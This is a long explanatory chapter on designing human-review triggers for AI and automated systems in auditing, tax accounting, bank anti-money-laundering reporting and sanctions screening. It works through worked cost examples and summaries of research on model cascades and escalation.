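An error in a company's accounts is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on those accounts. Auditors express the materiality threshold as a specific sum of money, which helps them decide how much to test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) requires this for audits of US listed companies in *AS 2105* (2010).

Auditors commonly take a percentage of a benchmark such as profit before tax. Suppose a company earns £100 million and its auditor chooses 5 percent:

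| Level | Calculation | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of profit | £5 million | Judging the accounts as a whole |
| Performance materiality | 75% of overall materiality | £3.75 million | Planning tests, with a margin for errors nobody finds |
| Clearly trivial threshold | 5% of overall materiality | £250,000 | Ignoring errors too small to add up |

Suppose the audit finds three errors that each overstate profit by £2 million. Each is below the performance level of £3.75 million, but their total of £6 million exceeds the materiality level of £5 million. An AI tool that escalated only single errors above the materiality level would escalate none of them. The tool should instead record every error above £250,000 and escalate as the total approaches £5 million. Some audit firms already make their teams consult technical specialists when uncorrected errors add up to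 nearly the performance level.

The materiality level depends heavily on who does the audit. The *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) from the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, compared the guidance of eight firms. For a listed company with £100 million of profit, the maximum level was £5 million at three firms, £8 million at one and £10 million at four. If the auditor used net assets of £500 million as the benchmark instead, the level could be anywhere from £1 million to £25 million. A higher level means less testing. When one company's audit committee persuaded its auditor to lower the level, the audit fee went up.

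Standard percentages can also cause needless work. FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* (2026) summarises a discussion among practitioners and doesn't represent the regulator's own views. Many participants thought the ranges from the 2017 review had become a standard that auditors were afraid to depart from, partly because inspectors might criticise them. A business with one owner and no loans may tolerate larger errors than those ranges allow.

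### Why a percentage is not enough

SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, considers a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4 percent. Its managers and auditor call the errors immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent. The staff rejected this reasoning. They accept 5 percent as a first step, but found no basis in law or the accounting literature for relying on a percentage alone. A smaller error may be material if it:

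- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in a trend;
- hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- makes the company appear to comply with a regulation or a loan agreement;
- increases managers' pay;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

Suppose the company with £100 million of reported profit has a loan that requires profit of at least £98 million. A £3 million overstatement is under the £5 million materiality level, but the true profit is £97 million, so the lender may be able to demand its money back. Software can catch this if it stores the limits that matter to the company, such as loan conditions and bonus targets, and escalates any error whose correction would move a figure past one of them. This is still an amount trigger, but the threshold for overstated profit falls from £5 million to £2 million.

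Numerical thresholds work less well for deliberate errors. The SEC staff thought investors would generally care if managers deliberately misstated earnings by just less than a percentage threshold, however small the sum. A system should therefore send any error that shows signs of intent to a human reviewer, whatever the amount.

The PCAOB standard states that it usually isn't practical to design tests for errors that are material only because of their nature, not their size. But it requires auditors to set lower materiality levels for particular accounts if smaller errors there could influence investors, for example where a company does business with its own directors. Auditors therefore use amounts to decide where to look, then judge whether the errors they find are material.

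Managers can also use judgment to excuse large errors. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied correspondence between companies and the SEC. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin. These companies aren't typical, since the SEC had already questioned them, and some managers may have been right. But managers have an interest in avoiding a correction. A designer can let the software lower a threshold by itself but require a named person to approve any reason for ignoring an error above the threshold.

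### Missing evidence and the auditor's opinion

A tax preparer who can't find a record may be able to file an estimate, but in an audit, missing evidence can change the audit opinion even if nobody finds an error.

Suppose the company reports £20 million of stock in a warehouse that the auditor can't enter. The auditor first looks for other evidence, such as a later count adjusted for deliveries in between. If that fails, the stock could be wrong by more than £5 million, and the auditor normally gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for the stock. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts much more widely, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. The SEC generally accepts neither from a listed company when the cause is missing evidence, so being unable to enter the warehouse can delay the company's annual filing.

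If this year's stock count is missing and an AI tool uses last year's instead, the auditor may approve accounts that should receive a qualified opinion. The log should show each attempt to replace the missing count. Software can make those attempts, but the partner who signs the audit must decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Uncertain tax positions in company accounts

A company that claims a doubtful deduction also has to decide how much of the tax saving to show in its accounts. The US accounting standard ASC 740 sets two steps:

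1. **Recognition.** The company may count a saving only if its position is more likely than not to succeed on its technical merits. It has to assume that the tax authority will examine the position and know all the relevant facts.
2. **Measurement.** It then records the largest saving that it has a more than 50 percent chance of keeping after a settlement.

Suppose a deduction saves a company $1 million in tax, and its advisers think a court would be 60 percent likely to allow it. The position passes the recognition test. Many disputes end in compromise, so the advisers also estimate how much of the saving the company would keep:

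| Saving kept | Probability | Probability of keeping at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 30% | 30% |
| $700,000 | 25% | 55% |
| $400,000 | 30% | 85% |
| $0 | 15% | 100% |

The company records a saving of $700,000 and a liability for the other $300,000. The average outcome is $595,000, but the standard doesn't use averages. If the advisers had estimated a 45 percent chance of success in court, the company would have recorded no saving, however likely a good settlement was.

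Small errors in these probabilities can greatly change the recorded saving when the cumulative chance is near 50 percent. If the chance of keeping exactly $700,000 were 19 percent instead of 25, and the chance of keeping exactly $400,000 were 36 percent, the company would have only a 49 percent chance of keeping at least $700,000, so it would record $400,000. A change of four points instead of six would not have affected the recorded amount. Software should recalculate the saving with slightly different probabilities and escalate the position if the recorded amount changes materially.

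All three triggers can apply to one position. Its chance of success may depend on a contested legal question, and the argument for it may rely on a missing contract. Materiality determines whether the position is worth reviewing, because companies needn't apply the standard to immaterial items. Accounting rules can also be stricter than tax rules. A position with a 40 percent chance of success may have enough support to avoid a penalty, but the company can't record any of the saving in its accounts.

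### Human review of AI in audits

The FRC published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) in March, and the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. Under the guidance, the amount of review depends on how the auditor will use the output, how well the tool did in testing and how much harm an unnoticed error could do. There is no fixed share of outputs that people must check. Reviewers need enough expertise to spot mistakes, and may have to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's.

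The guidance gives two hypothetical examples with very different approaches to review. In one, an AI tool summarises board minutes, but an auditor still has to read the minutes and so can notice if the tool has left something out.

In the other, a tool searches a company's sales contracts for signs that the company might have recorded revenue wrongly, such as refund terms. It gives each contract a risk score, and auditors test only the contracts that score above a threshold. The tool refers a clause to an auditor when its confidence is low, but nobody checks how it classified each contract.

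The contract tool's escalation rule depends partly on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Sadowski and Chudziak's tax tests suggest that this is risky, since accurate models kept calculating despite most contradictions. The FRC's hypothetical firm tests whether the tool escalates deliberately ambiguous contracts. A real firm should also test it on contracts that seem clear but contain two conflicting clauses, and could run a separate check for conflicts.

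The guidance also tells auditors to watch for signs that low-scoring contracts are riskier than expected. This safeguard is weak by itself because the auditors see only the high-scoring contracts.

American auditors have less specific guidance. In 2024, PCAOB staff wrote that supervisors should review AI-assisted work with "the same level of diligence" as other work, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, says the PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI. In November 2025, PCAOB board members called for clear rules and proportionate oversight, the law firm King & Spalding reported.

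Evidence from real audits is scarce. In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator found that the largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that doesn't measure this can't tell whether its reviewers are catching the tools' errors.

### Bank reporting thresholds

US banks file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A currency transaction report records a large cash transaction, even if nothing looks wrong. A suspicious activity report describes a transaction that may involve a crime. Banks filed most of the 20.5 million currency reports and many of the 4.7 million suspicious activity reports that financial institutions submitted in fiscal 2024.

 

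ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives both totals. The main US thresholds in late 2026 are:

| Duty | Threshold | Does it need judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash in one day | No, software can add up the cash |
| Suspicious activity report by a bank | $5,000 or more | Yes, somebody has to decide what is suspicious |
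| Keeping records of a transfer and passing on the sender's details | $3,000 or more | No |

These thresholds may change. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising the two reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). FinCEN had proposed cutting the $3,000 threshold for some cross-border transfers to $250 but withdrew the plan in November, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. Lower limits apply in some places, such as Texas and New Mexico, where an order requires certain money services businesses to report cash transactions from $1,000 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*).

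The $10,000 threshold is an amount trigger that requires a form instead of a human review. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counts about 167 million of these forms in ten years. If the threshold had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks and other institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports each year since 2014.

Raising the threshold for suspicious activity reports would have a smaller effect than raising the one for currency reports. GAO cites a FinCEN analysis showing that doubling both thresholds in 2018 would have cut banks' currency reports by 65 percent but their suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent. Most reported cash transactions were evidently not far above the $10,000 threshold, while most suspicious ones were well above their $5,000 threshold.

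### Structuring

Someone who wants to avoid a currency report can split the cash into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. For example, a customer with $27,000 could deposit $9,000 on each of three days, and no deposit would trigger a report. Splitting cash to avoid the report is a federal crime, even if the customer earned the cash honestly.

A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the customer could make smaller deposits. A bank can instead add up deposits over several days and across linked accounts. A trigger that fires when the cash deposited in five days exceeds $10,000 would catch the $27,000.

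The amount trigger would also catch a restaurant that deposits $9,000 every evening. The facts trigger then tests whether the bank's file on the customer explains the deposits. If the file shows daily takings of about $9,000, the deposits make sense. The same pattern looks odd for a consultant whose clients all pay by bank transfer.

FinCEN and the US bank regulators took a similar view in October 2025, when they told banks that transactions close to $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid reporting. This should reduce needless reports on shops and restaurants, but it makes good customer files more important.

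### Incomplete customer files

A bank's file should show who the customer is, who owns the business and what kind of transactions to expect. If the owner's name is missing or differs between two records, the bank can usually ask the customer or check a company register.

Asking the customer for an explanation works less well than it does in tax once the bank suspects a crime. A launderer can answer quickly and convincingly, so the bank can't always learn much from a plausible reply. US law also forbids banks to tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report. A bank would break the law if its software automatically wrote, "We have reported this payment. Can you explain it?" The bank can still ask routine questions about the business, but a person should check any message prompted by an alert about suspicious activity.

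Routine requests for information can also become excessive. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring institutions to collect and verify the same ownership information whenever an existing business customer opens another account. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the proposal covers 14,554 institutions and about 5.46 million account openings a year. A facts trigger fits this approach well because it prompts a new check when information is missing or has changed. But the bank has to notice the change. A company sold to a criminal may keep the same name, address and accounts, so the bank also needs outside records or occasional fresh checks.

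### False alerts and missed crimes

Software flags far more transactions than banks report. *Are we winning the war on financial crime?*, by the consultancy Global Economics Group, cites a rough estimate that only 1 to 5 percent of alerts lead to a suspicious activity report. A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, found a similar rate. The 19 institutions surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or 4 for every 100 alerts. One report can cover several alerts, so the share of alerts that contributed to a report may have been higher.

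Neither figure measures accuracy. A report describes a suspicion, and many reported customers have done nothing wrong. An alert that a bank closes without a report may have involved a real crime. A tax firm can often find out the correct answer later, but a bank seldom does, so the bank can't measure e and h as easily.

A trigger can be worth having even if most of its alerts are false. Suppose 4 percent of alerts deserve a report, a review costs $60, and reviewers wrongly close 1 alert in 100. Closing every alert automatically would miss all 4 percent. By the earlier formula, (e − h)L > r, the reviews are worth their cost if a missed report does more than $2,000 of harm:

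(0.04 − 0.01)L > $60

Freezing an account is harder to justify than asking an employee to review it. If a bank freezes the accounts behind 100 alerts and 96 of the customers are innocent, a loss of $500 for each innocent customer comes to $48,000. Freezing all the accounts makes sense only if it prevents an average of more than $12,000 of harm in the other four cases. A bank should therefore set a much higher threshold for freezing than for review.

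Reviews are a large expense for banks. Each suspicious activity report costs between $300 and $18,000, according to GAO figures summarised by Napier AI, a software vendor. About 83 percent of this spending went on monitoring transactions and investigating alerts. Automating that work would save a lot of money, and banks have an incentive to measure those savings more carefully than the crimes they miss.

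US prosecutors found that TD Bank's American business left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The system produced no alerts for those transactions, so even careful reviewers couldn't have caught crimes in them.

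AI may reduce both missed suspicious activity and false alerts. HSBC reported that a system it developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old one, with about 60 percent fewer alerts. These are the companies' own figures from 2023, and they don't show how much crime neither system caught. A stronger test would have investigators examine a random sample of transactions that neither system had flagged.

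Regulators are still working out what human review they expect. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would match human oversight to the risk of each AI system. In the US, two congressmen urged FinCEN in June 2026 to let institutions use AI throughout their anti-money-laundering programs (Ripon Advance, *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI*, 2026). FinCEN's wider overhaul of those programs was still a proposal in October (Haque, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, 2026).

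Existing guidance could make automated decisions harder to inspect. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators said that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves time on obvious false alarms. But if software closes an alert without recording a reason, an inspector can't tell whether it missed something. A bank that automates these decisions should keep a short record anyway, since doing so adds almost no work.

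### Sanctions screening

Sanctions laws forbid banks and other businesses from dealing with listed people, companies and governments. In the US, a business can be liable for a prohibited payment of any size, even if it didn't know the payment was prohibited. For most sanctions programs, the maximum civil penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount of more than $350,000, whichever is greater. The authorities usually settle for much less, but the penalty depends little on the size of the payment.

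Sending only transactions above a set amount to a human reviewer offers little protection against sanctions violations. In 2021 BitPay, a company that processes digital currency payments, agreed to pay $507,375 to settle a case involving 2,102 transactions with people in sanctioned places. The transactions were worth about $129,000 in total, or roughly $61 each on average. A transaction of that size would fall below a $5,000 threshold, and even below a $100 one.

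BitPay checked the merchants it worked for but didn't use the location data it held about their customers. A facts trigger that compared each customer's location with the list of sanctioned places could have stopped many of these payments automatically.

Names are harder to compare than places. A common name may match a listed person's, and a bank that holds every such payment will delay payments for many innocent customers. Software can clear most of these matches by comparing dates of birth, nationalities and addresses. If the date of birth is missing and the other details don't settle the match, the bank should hold the payment and ask for the date of birth.

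Checking a company's ownership can require both facts and legal judgment. Under US sanctions rules, a company is blocked if listed people together own at least half of it, even if the company itself isn't listed. Two listed owners with 30 and 25 percent are enough. Software can add up the shares if the file names all the owners.

Britain also applies its sanctions to companies that a listed person controls, and control is harder to define. In 2023 England's Court of Appeal suggested that President Putin could control Russian companies through his political office. Later that year a High Court judge took a narrower view, that the test concerns influence a person already has rather than influence they could acquire. Whether a payment to a Russian company is legal may depend on which view is right, even when every fact about the company's ownership is known. The contested-law trigger should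 send that payment to a sanctions lawyer, whatever its value.

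## Combine the triggers and compare their costs

A firm that uses all three triggers has to decide which reviews are worth paying for and who should do each one. Suppose a tax firm's system decides 10,000 cases a year, and each case belongs to one of four groups.

| Group | Cases | L | e | Wrong decisions | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, small | 8,000 | $200 | 1% | 80 | $16,000 |
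| Routine, large | 1,000 | $5,000 | 1% | 10 | $50,000 |
| Missing fact | 600 | $800 | 40% | 240 | $192,000 |
| Contested law | 400 | $3,000 | 30% | 120 | $360,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | 450 | $618,000 |

A decision on a contested question counts as wrong here if a court later rejects it, so the 30 percent figure is a forecast that the firm can't check yet. The missing-fact and contested-law groups together contain a tenth of the cases but account for 89 percent of the expected loss.

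The firm can buy three kinds of review. A generalist costs $100 and leaves 0.5 percent of routine cases and 25 percent of contested ones wrong. For $140, the firm can get a missing fact and have an employee finish the case, which leaves 3 percent wrong. A legal specialist costs $400 and leaves 10 percent of contested cases wrong.

| Rule | Reviews | Wrong decisions left | Cost of reviews | Loss from errors | Total |
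|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 450 | $0 | $618,000 | $618,000 |
| Amount trigger at $2,500, generalist | 1,400 | 425 | $140,000 | $533,000 | $673,000 |
| Facts trigger, obtain the fact | 600 | 228 | $84,000 | $440,400 | $524,400 |
| Contested-law trigger, specialist | 400 | 370 | $160,000 | $378,000 | $538,000 |
| Facts and contested-law triggers | 1,000 | 148 | $244,000 | $200,400 | $444,400 |
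| Generalist reviews everything | 10,000 | 325 | $1,000,000 | $477,000 | $1,477,000 |

The amount trigger costs more than no review at all. Reviewing the large routine cases costs $100,000 and avoids $25,000 of losses. The trigger saves money on the contested cases, where $40,000 of reviews avoids $60,000 of losses. But 1,270 of its 1,400 reviews are needless, and all 240 wrong decisions with a missing fact take effect without review.

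Changing the threshold doesn't help. At $4,000 the total rises to $693,000, because the contested cases no longer reach a reviewer. At $500 the total is $685,000, because the missing-fact cases now go to generalists who don't have the fact either. If those generalists get 30 percent of the cases wrong, each case costs $340 ($100 for the review and $240 in expected losses), compared with $320 without a review.

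The cost of each correction also differs greatly. The amount trigger results in 25 fewer wrong decisions than no review, at $5,600 each. Using specialists prevents 80 at $2,000 each, and obtaining the facts prevents 222 at about $380 each.

The facts and contested-law triggers together cost the firm $244,000, while most of the $417,600 reduction in losses goes to its clients and the treasury.

The cost of reviewing every case is worth including, even if nobody would do that here, because a weak system can cost more. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, sending every case to a professional would have cost $270 a case. GPT-5 got 76 of the 100 cases right when it calculated the tax directly, but its mistakes cost about $299 a case. The margin of error was almost as large as that cost, so the comparison is close, but 76 percent accuracy didn't guarantee a saving.

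### Which results depend on the numbers

All these figures are invented, so a designer should use the formula (e − h)L > r to check how much each could vary before the conclusion changes.

| Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|
| Obtaining missing facts pays | A cost above $296 a case, or e below 20.5% |
| Specialists pay | A fee above $600, or h above about 16.7% |
| Reviewing large routine cases doesn't pay | e above 2.5% |
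| Reviewing small routine cases doesn't pay | e above 50.5% |

The result for small routine cases is very safe, since a system that got half of them wrong would never go into use. The result for large routine cases is much less so. A generalist's review pays once e exceeds

0.5% + $100 / $5,000 = 2.5%

If e were 4 percent, reviewing these 1,000 cases would save $75,000 instead of wasting $75,000. A firm may not know whether e is above or below 2.5 percent. If it checked 100 finished cases and found one error, e could still be 2.5 percent, because a system with that error rate would produce one error or none in more than a quarter of such samples. Until the firm has checked several hundred cases, it has a good reason to keep reviewing the large ones.

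The evidence for using specialists is the weakest, because their h is also a forecast. If they predict court decisions no better than the software does, a $400 review is worthwhile only when their advice, such as disclosing the position, cuts the loss from $3,000 to less than about $1,670.

The number of cases in each group changes the totals but not which reviews are worth their cost, as long as the cases are unrelated and the firm can hire enough reviewers. If the firm has only $100,000 to spend, it should obtain the missing facts first, because each dollar spent on facts avoids $2.11 of losses, compared with $1.50 for each dollar spent on specialists.

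### When many cases raise the same question

The table assumes 400 separate legal reviews. If all 400 cases raise one question, the firm can instead buy a single thorough opinion for $20,000 and apply it to every case. Suppose the opinion has the same 10 percent chance of being wrong:

$20,000 + 0.1 × 400 × $3,000 = $140,000

This cuts the expected cost of the contested cases from $280,000 to $140,000. With the facts trigger also in use, the total for the year falls to $304,400.

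The risk is that all the errors now occur together. The firm's answer has a 90 percent chance of causing no loss and a 10 percent chance of causing a $1.2 million loss. If 400 specialists made their mistakes independently, about 40 cases would be wrong, and the loss would be between roughly $84,000 and $156,000 19 times in 20. A firm with $1 million of insurance could survive the losses from independent mistakes in almost any year, but it could not survive a $1.2 million loss.

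Separate reviews are less safe than this suggests, though, because specialists who read the same rulings will often make the same mistake. And a firm without any review already has a 30 percent chance of losing the whole $1.2 million at once, because its software gives every client the same answer.

The better response is to buy the single opinion and then reduce the damage if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose that for $50 a case the firm can keep the cases open, for example by filing protective refund claims, and that this cuts L from $3,000 to $500. The largest possible loss falls to $200,000. The expected cost falls too:

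$20,000 + $20,000 + 0.1 × $200,000 = $60,000

At $400 a review, a $20,000 opinion saves money only if more than 50 cases share the question. If the 400 cases were spread evenly over 20 questions, 20 opinions would cost $400,000, compared with $160,000 for separate reviews. The firm would then do better to ask for shorter opinions or review the cases one by one.

Someone also has to confirm that the cases are the same. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, already handles shared questions this way, although its rules are for disputes that its own staff work on. HMRC's *Resolving tax disputes* calls a risk that applies to several separate taxpayers an "issue". *Issues board remits* (HMRC, 2024) explains that boards agree an approach to each issue and staff then decide individual cases in line with it.

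Under HMRC's *Tax Disputes Resolution Board remit* (2024), the largest disputes go to a senior board. If many taxpayers in a project raise the same point and at least one of their cases is large enough for the board, the first case to settle must go there, however small it is. Later cases can skip the board only if a deputy director agrees that each one matches the case already decided. A tax firm could copy this by having software group the cases and a named specialist approve each match. A client whose contract differs in one clause should not get the group's answer automatically.

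### The order of the checks

The system should run its checks in a fixed order and send each case to whoever can resolve it.

| Step | Check | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the law require a person to review this case? | The person the law names, such as the supervisor of an IRS employee who proposes a penalty |
| 2 | Is a fact missing or in conflict, and could it change the result? | Whoever holds the fact, such as the client, an employer or a broker; an employee then reads the reply |
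| 3 | Does the result depend on a contested legal question? | The specialist responsible for that question |
| 4 | Is (e − h)L greater than r? | A generalist |

A case that passes all four checks takes effect automatically, unless the firm picks it for a random check.

Legally required reviews come first because they apply regardless of cost. At this point, the system only needs to identify the required review and reserve time for it before the deadline, since the reviewer will usually do better after the missing facts have arrived. If an IRS supervisor approves a penalty before anyone has asked for the purchase price, the approval may satisfy the statute without preventing the error.

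Getting the facts usually comes before reviewing the law because it costs less and may make the legal question irrelevant. Suppose a case has a missing fact, which costs $140 to get, and a contested legal question, which costs $400 to review. Let p be the probability that the fact makes the legal review unnecessary, and q the probability that the legal answer makes the fact unnecessary.

- Asking for the fact first costs $140 + (1 − p) × $400 on average.
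- Asking the lawyer first costs $400 + (1 − q) × $140 on average.

Asking for the fact first is cheaper whenever 400p exceeds 140q. For it to make sense to start with the lawyer, the legal answer would have to be almost three times as likely to make the fact unnecessary as the fact is to make the legal answer unnecessary. If the firm already has an opinion on the legal question, it should apply that first, because doing so costs nothing and can save a client from searching for a receipt for a deduction the firm has already decided not to claim.

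The cost threshold comes last because the earlier steps change the error rate, e. Before the missing fact arrives, the system is wrong 40 percent of the time, and a generalist can do little about it. After the employee has finished the case, the error rate is 3 percent. If a further check by a generalist would reduce this to 0.5 percent, the check is worth its $100 cost only when L exceeds $4,000. The decision in an ordinary $800 case can therefore take effect without the check, while a $20,000 case should get one.

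### Cases that fire two triggers

If each trigger has its own queue, the firm may pay twice for the same case. In the invented caseload, the 400 contested cases also exceed the $2,500 amount threshold. If the firm uses a separate queue for each of the three triggers, and generalists can't catch the specialists' mistakes, it pays $40,000 for second reviews of the contested cases that add nothing. Its reviews of the large routine cases also cost $75,000 more than they save. The total cost is $559,400, which is $115,000 more than with the facts and contested-law triggers alone.

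The system should therefore combine the triggers before it creates a review:

| Triggers that fire | Where the case goes |
|---|---|
| Facts and amount | Request the fact, then recalculate e and apply the cost threshold |
| Facts and contested law | Request the fact, then send the case to the specialist if the question still matters |
| Contested law and amount | Send it to the specialist; a very large sum may justify a second specialist |
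| All three | Request the fact, then send it to the specialist, with the amount determining how senior |
| A required review and any other | Resolve the other trigger first if the deadline allows, then send it to the required reviewer |

Under these rules, a large amount affects how urgent the review is and how senior the reviewer is, but it isn't a reason to send a contested question to someone who can't answer it.

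Large organisations can avoid duplicate reviews by assigning disputes to tiers, as HMRC does. According to HMRC's annual report for 2022 to 2023, caseworkers decide most disputes, with oversight from managers and advice from specialists where necessary. A lower board takes over when the tax at risk exceeds £15 million for a large business or £5 million for any other taxpayer. HMRC's senior board considers disputes over at least £100 million of tax and makes recommendations to the agency's commissioners. It can also decide smaller disputes with unusual or novel features, such as a legal argument that neither side has used before.

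Under HMRC's *Customer Compliance Group Disputes Resolution Board remit*, the lower board can decide a £15 million dispute only if it isn't already a matter for the senior board, so a dispute that meets both boards' tests goes only to the senior board. Even in a £100 million case, a dispute over less than £15 million can stay below the senior board if it meets certain conditions. For example, it must have no novel features, all the relevant officials must agree, and it must not affect litigation in other cases.

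HMRC measures the tax at stake as the amount that would be due if the taxpayer conceded everything, regardless of how strong the arguments are. Officials therefore can't keep a case from the board by calling the taxpayer's position weak. The novelty test is more open to judgment, but officials can use it to refer a dispute of any size.

Sometimes only part of a case needs to go to a reviewer. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. When the researchers added human ratings for the best set of three aspects, they predicted reviewers' overall scores almost as accurately as with human ratings for all ten.

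Their method chooses an aspect if human ratings vary in ways the AI's ratings don't track and if that variation affects the final score. A large gap between human and AI ratings isn't enough. If the AI rates every paper one point too high, software can subtract the point. Likewise, a tax firm shouldn't pay for repeated reviews of an error that is always the same size.

For a return with a missing purchase price and a disputed deduction, the firm could ask the broker for the price and show the lawyer only the deduction and any facts that affect it. The evidence is indirect, because no reviewer in the study received three questions. A language model extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, and Tan and colleagues warn that this probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper, while the doubtful entries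 on tax returns vary by client.

### A system that separates missing evidence from gaps in the rules

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents an escalation system for content moderation that records why a language model is uncertain. The model decides whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules by choosing one of four answers: yes, no, inconclusive because the evidence is insufficient, or inconclusive because the rules don't cover the case.

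A second, much simpler model then estimates whether the first model's answer is correct. It uses the probabilities the language model gave to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and the two "inconclusive" flags. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the case goes to a person. In this design, cases with insufficient evidence go to senior reviewers, and the platform handles gaps in the rules by updating its guidelines or retraining the model.

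Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. They tested the new system on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. In the text test, the language model GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in about 900 answers. The new system escalated 148 answers. The simplest good alternative, which escalated whenever the model's two most likely answers had similar probabilities, escalated 331. The reported cost was $38 with the new system, $132 with the alternative, and $127 with no escalation.

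That saving looks overstated because the study's cost formula counts the benefit of catching each error twice. It correctly leaves out the cost of errors that reviewers catch, but then also subtracts that cost from the total.

The published accuracy scores allow an estimate of the real saving. With a perfect reviewer and a cost ratio of 0.64, a review lowers the expected cost only if the escalated answer has more than a 64 percent chance of being wrong. The scores imply that about 105 of the 148 escalated answers were wrong, or 71 percent, so escalation saved about 7 percent compared with trusting every answer. With the simpler method, only about 117 of the 331 escalated answers were wrong, so it cost far more than no review. Although the new system chose cases much better than the simpler method, the same calculation suggests that it cost less than no review for only two of the seven language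 models in the text test.

The system also had mixed results on videos, helping some models and making little difference for others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, on the measure that weights both equally. Asking models to reason step by step made them more confident but didn't make their confidence more reliable, so the researchers left those results out of the main comparison.

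The two flags helped, since removing them from the second model raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models. But the test measured only whether the flags helped to predict errors. It did not check whether a case flagged for missing evidence really lacked evidence, which a tax firm needs to know before it can use the flags to send cases to different people. The language model also raises the flags itself, and Sadowski and Chudziak found that such a model may overlook a contradiction while it calculates, so ordinary code is safer where it can raise the flag.

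Tax cases also need to go to different people than content moderation cases do. A client can often supply a missing purchase price, but nobody can supply a clearer version of a blurred video, so a senior moderator may be the best person to judge it. A tax firm also can't fill a gap in the law by rewriting it, as a platform can with its own rules.

Bachar and colleagues used fixed costs for reviews and errors but acknowledge that real costs vary with severity and expertise. A single confidence threshold wouldn't suit both the small and the large routine cases in the invented caseload. The second model also needs hundreds of examples with known answers, which a firm won't have for contested questions.

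### From a small model to a large one to a person

A case doesn't have to go straight from a cheap model to a person. In a model cascade, a small model answers first, and a larger, more expensive one takes over if the answer looks doubtful. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, added a person as the last stage. Their system works as follows:

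1. The small model answers the question.
2. A model, preferably the larger one, estimates the probability that this answer is correct.
3. If the estimate itself is too uncertain, the question goes to a person.
4. Otherwise, the system accepts the answer if the probability is high enough, or has the large model answer again.
5. If the large model's result is also too uncertain, the question goes to a person.

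Having the large model check an answer costs less than having it write a new one. The system also adjusts its thresholds over time, using the correct answers people supply when it refers questions to them. It is designed to minimise the combined total of errors, computing costs and referrals to people. The researchers counted each referral as one-tenth of an error.

They tested the cascade mainly on two small Llama models, one with about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other with 8 billion. On easy school science questions, the accuracy gain per unit of extra computing cost was 118 percent higher when the large model did the checking than when it replaced the small model. On harder science questions, it was 38 percent higher. On two sets of medical questions there was no clear gain. In a separate test of 1,000 questions from each set, the self-adjusting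 cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone on three of the four sets. The conference version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, added a general-knowledge test and again found that the cascade beat single models in most cases.

Shaikh's version can switch models sooner. It monitors the small model's uncertainty as it writes an answer and can stop it partway through, which avoids generating the rest of an answer that is likely to be wrong.

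Using more than two models in a cascade brings little benefit. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared cascades built from eight models on five tests, using nine ways of deciding when to move to the next model. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

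Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the next. Bouchard tested this explanation with simulated confidence scores. When the scores depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model improved accuracy on four of the five tests. When the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared, the gains disappeared, because the cascade sent the later models many questions that they got wrong too.

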